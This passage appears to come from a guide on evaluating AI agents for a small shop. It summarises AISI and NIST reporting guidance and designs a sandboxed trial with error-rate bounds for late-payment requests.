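- test conditions close to those in which people will use the model

NAAIMES also advises evaluators to read the records of failed runs and sort the failures into categories, which would fill in the row on typical failures. For assessing risk, it suggests worst-case statistics instead of averages. However, the document is about automated tests of models. It excludes tests of agents, although many of its practices apply to them. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't help the shop choose between weights and thresholds.

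UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists reporting principles that the network's members had agreed on by February 2026. These include describing each evaluation separately and making the main findings clear to non-specialists. The members did not agree on how flexible report templates should be, so the one-page format is one option and not an official standard.

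In the US, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a related draft in January 2026, with a section on analysing and reporting results, and invited comments from readers of evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists. Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, used results from 22 models to show that a more elaborate statistical method can often measure uncertainty more precisely than current ones. An evaluator with a statistician's help could therefore improve on the simple margins in the example.

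### The local trial

A public benchmark can't show how a model will handle the shop's own policy, software and customers. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released in August, describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. A small shop needs a much simpler assessment, also built around its own goals.

The shop should write down its minimums before the trial. It can then run about ten past requests in a copy of the order system, where no real money moves, to find mistakes in the setup. NAAIMES recommends small first runs for the same reason.

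The main trial might use 100 ordinary requests and 100 late ones to expose any missing date checks. The shop should check the log of actions as well as the final state of each order, and read every failed run.

Even if the agent pays none of 100 late requests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. At 20 late requests a day, that would mean up to about four wrong payments a week. If the shop can't accept that many, it needs either a test of about 300 late requests without an error, to lower the upper limit to 1%, or software that blocks late payments whichever model it chooses.
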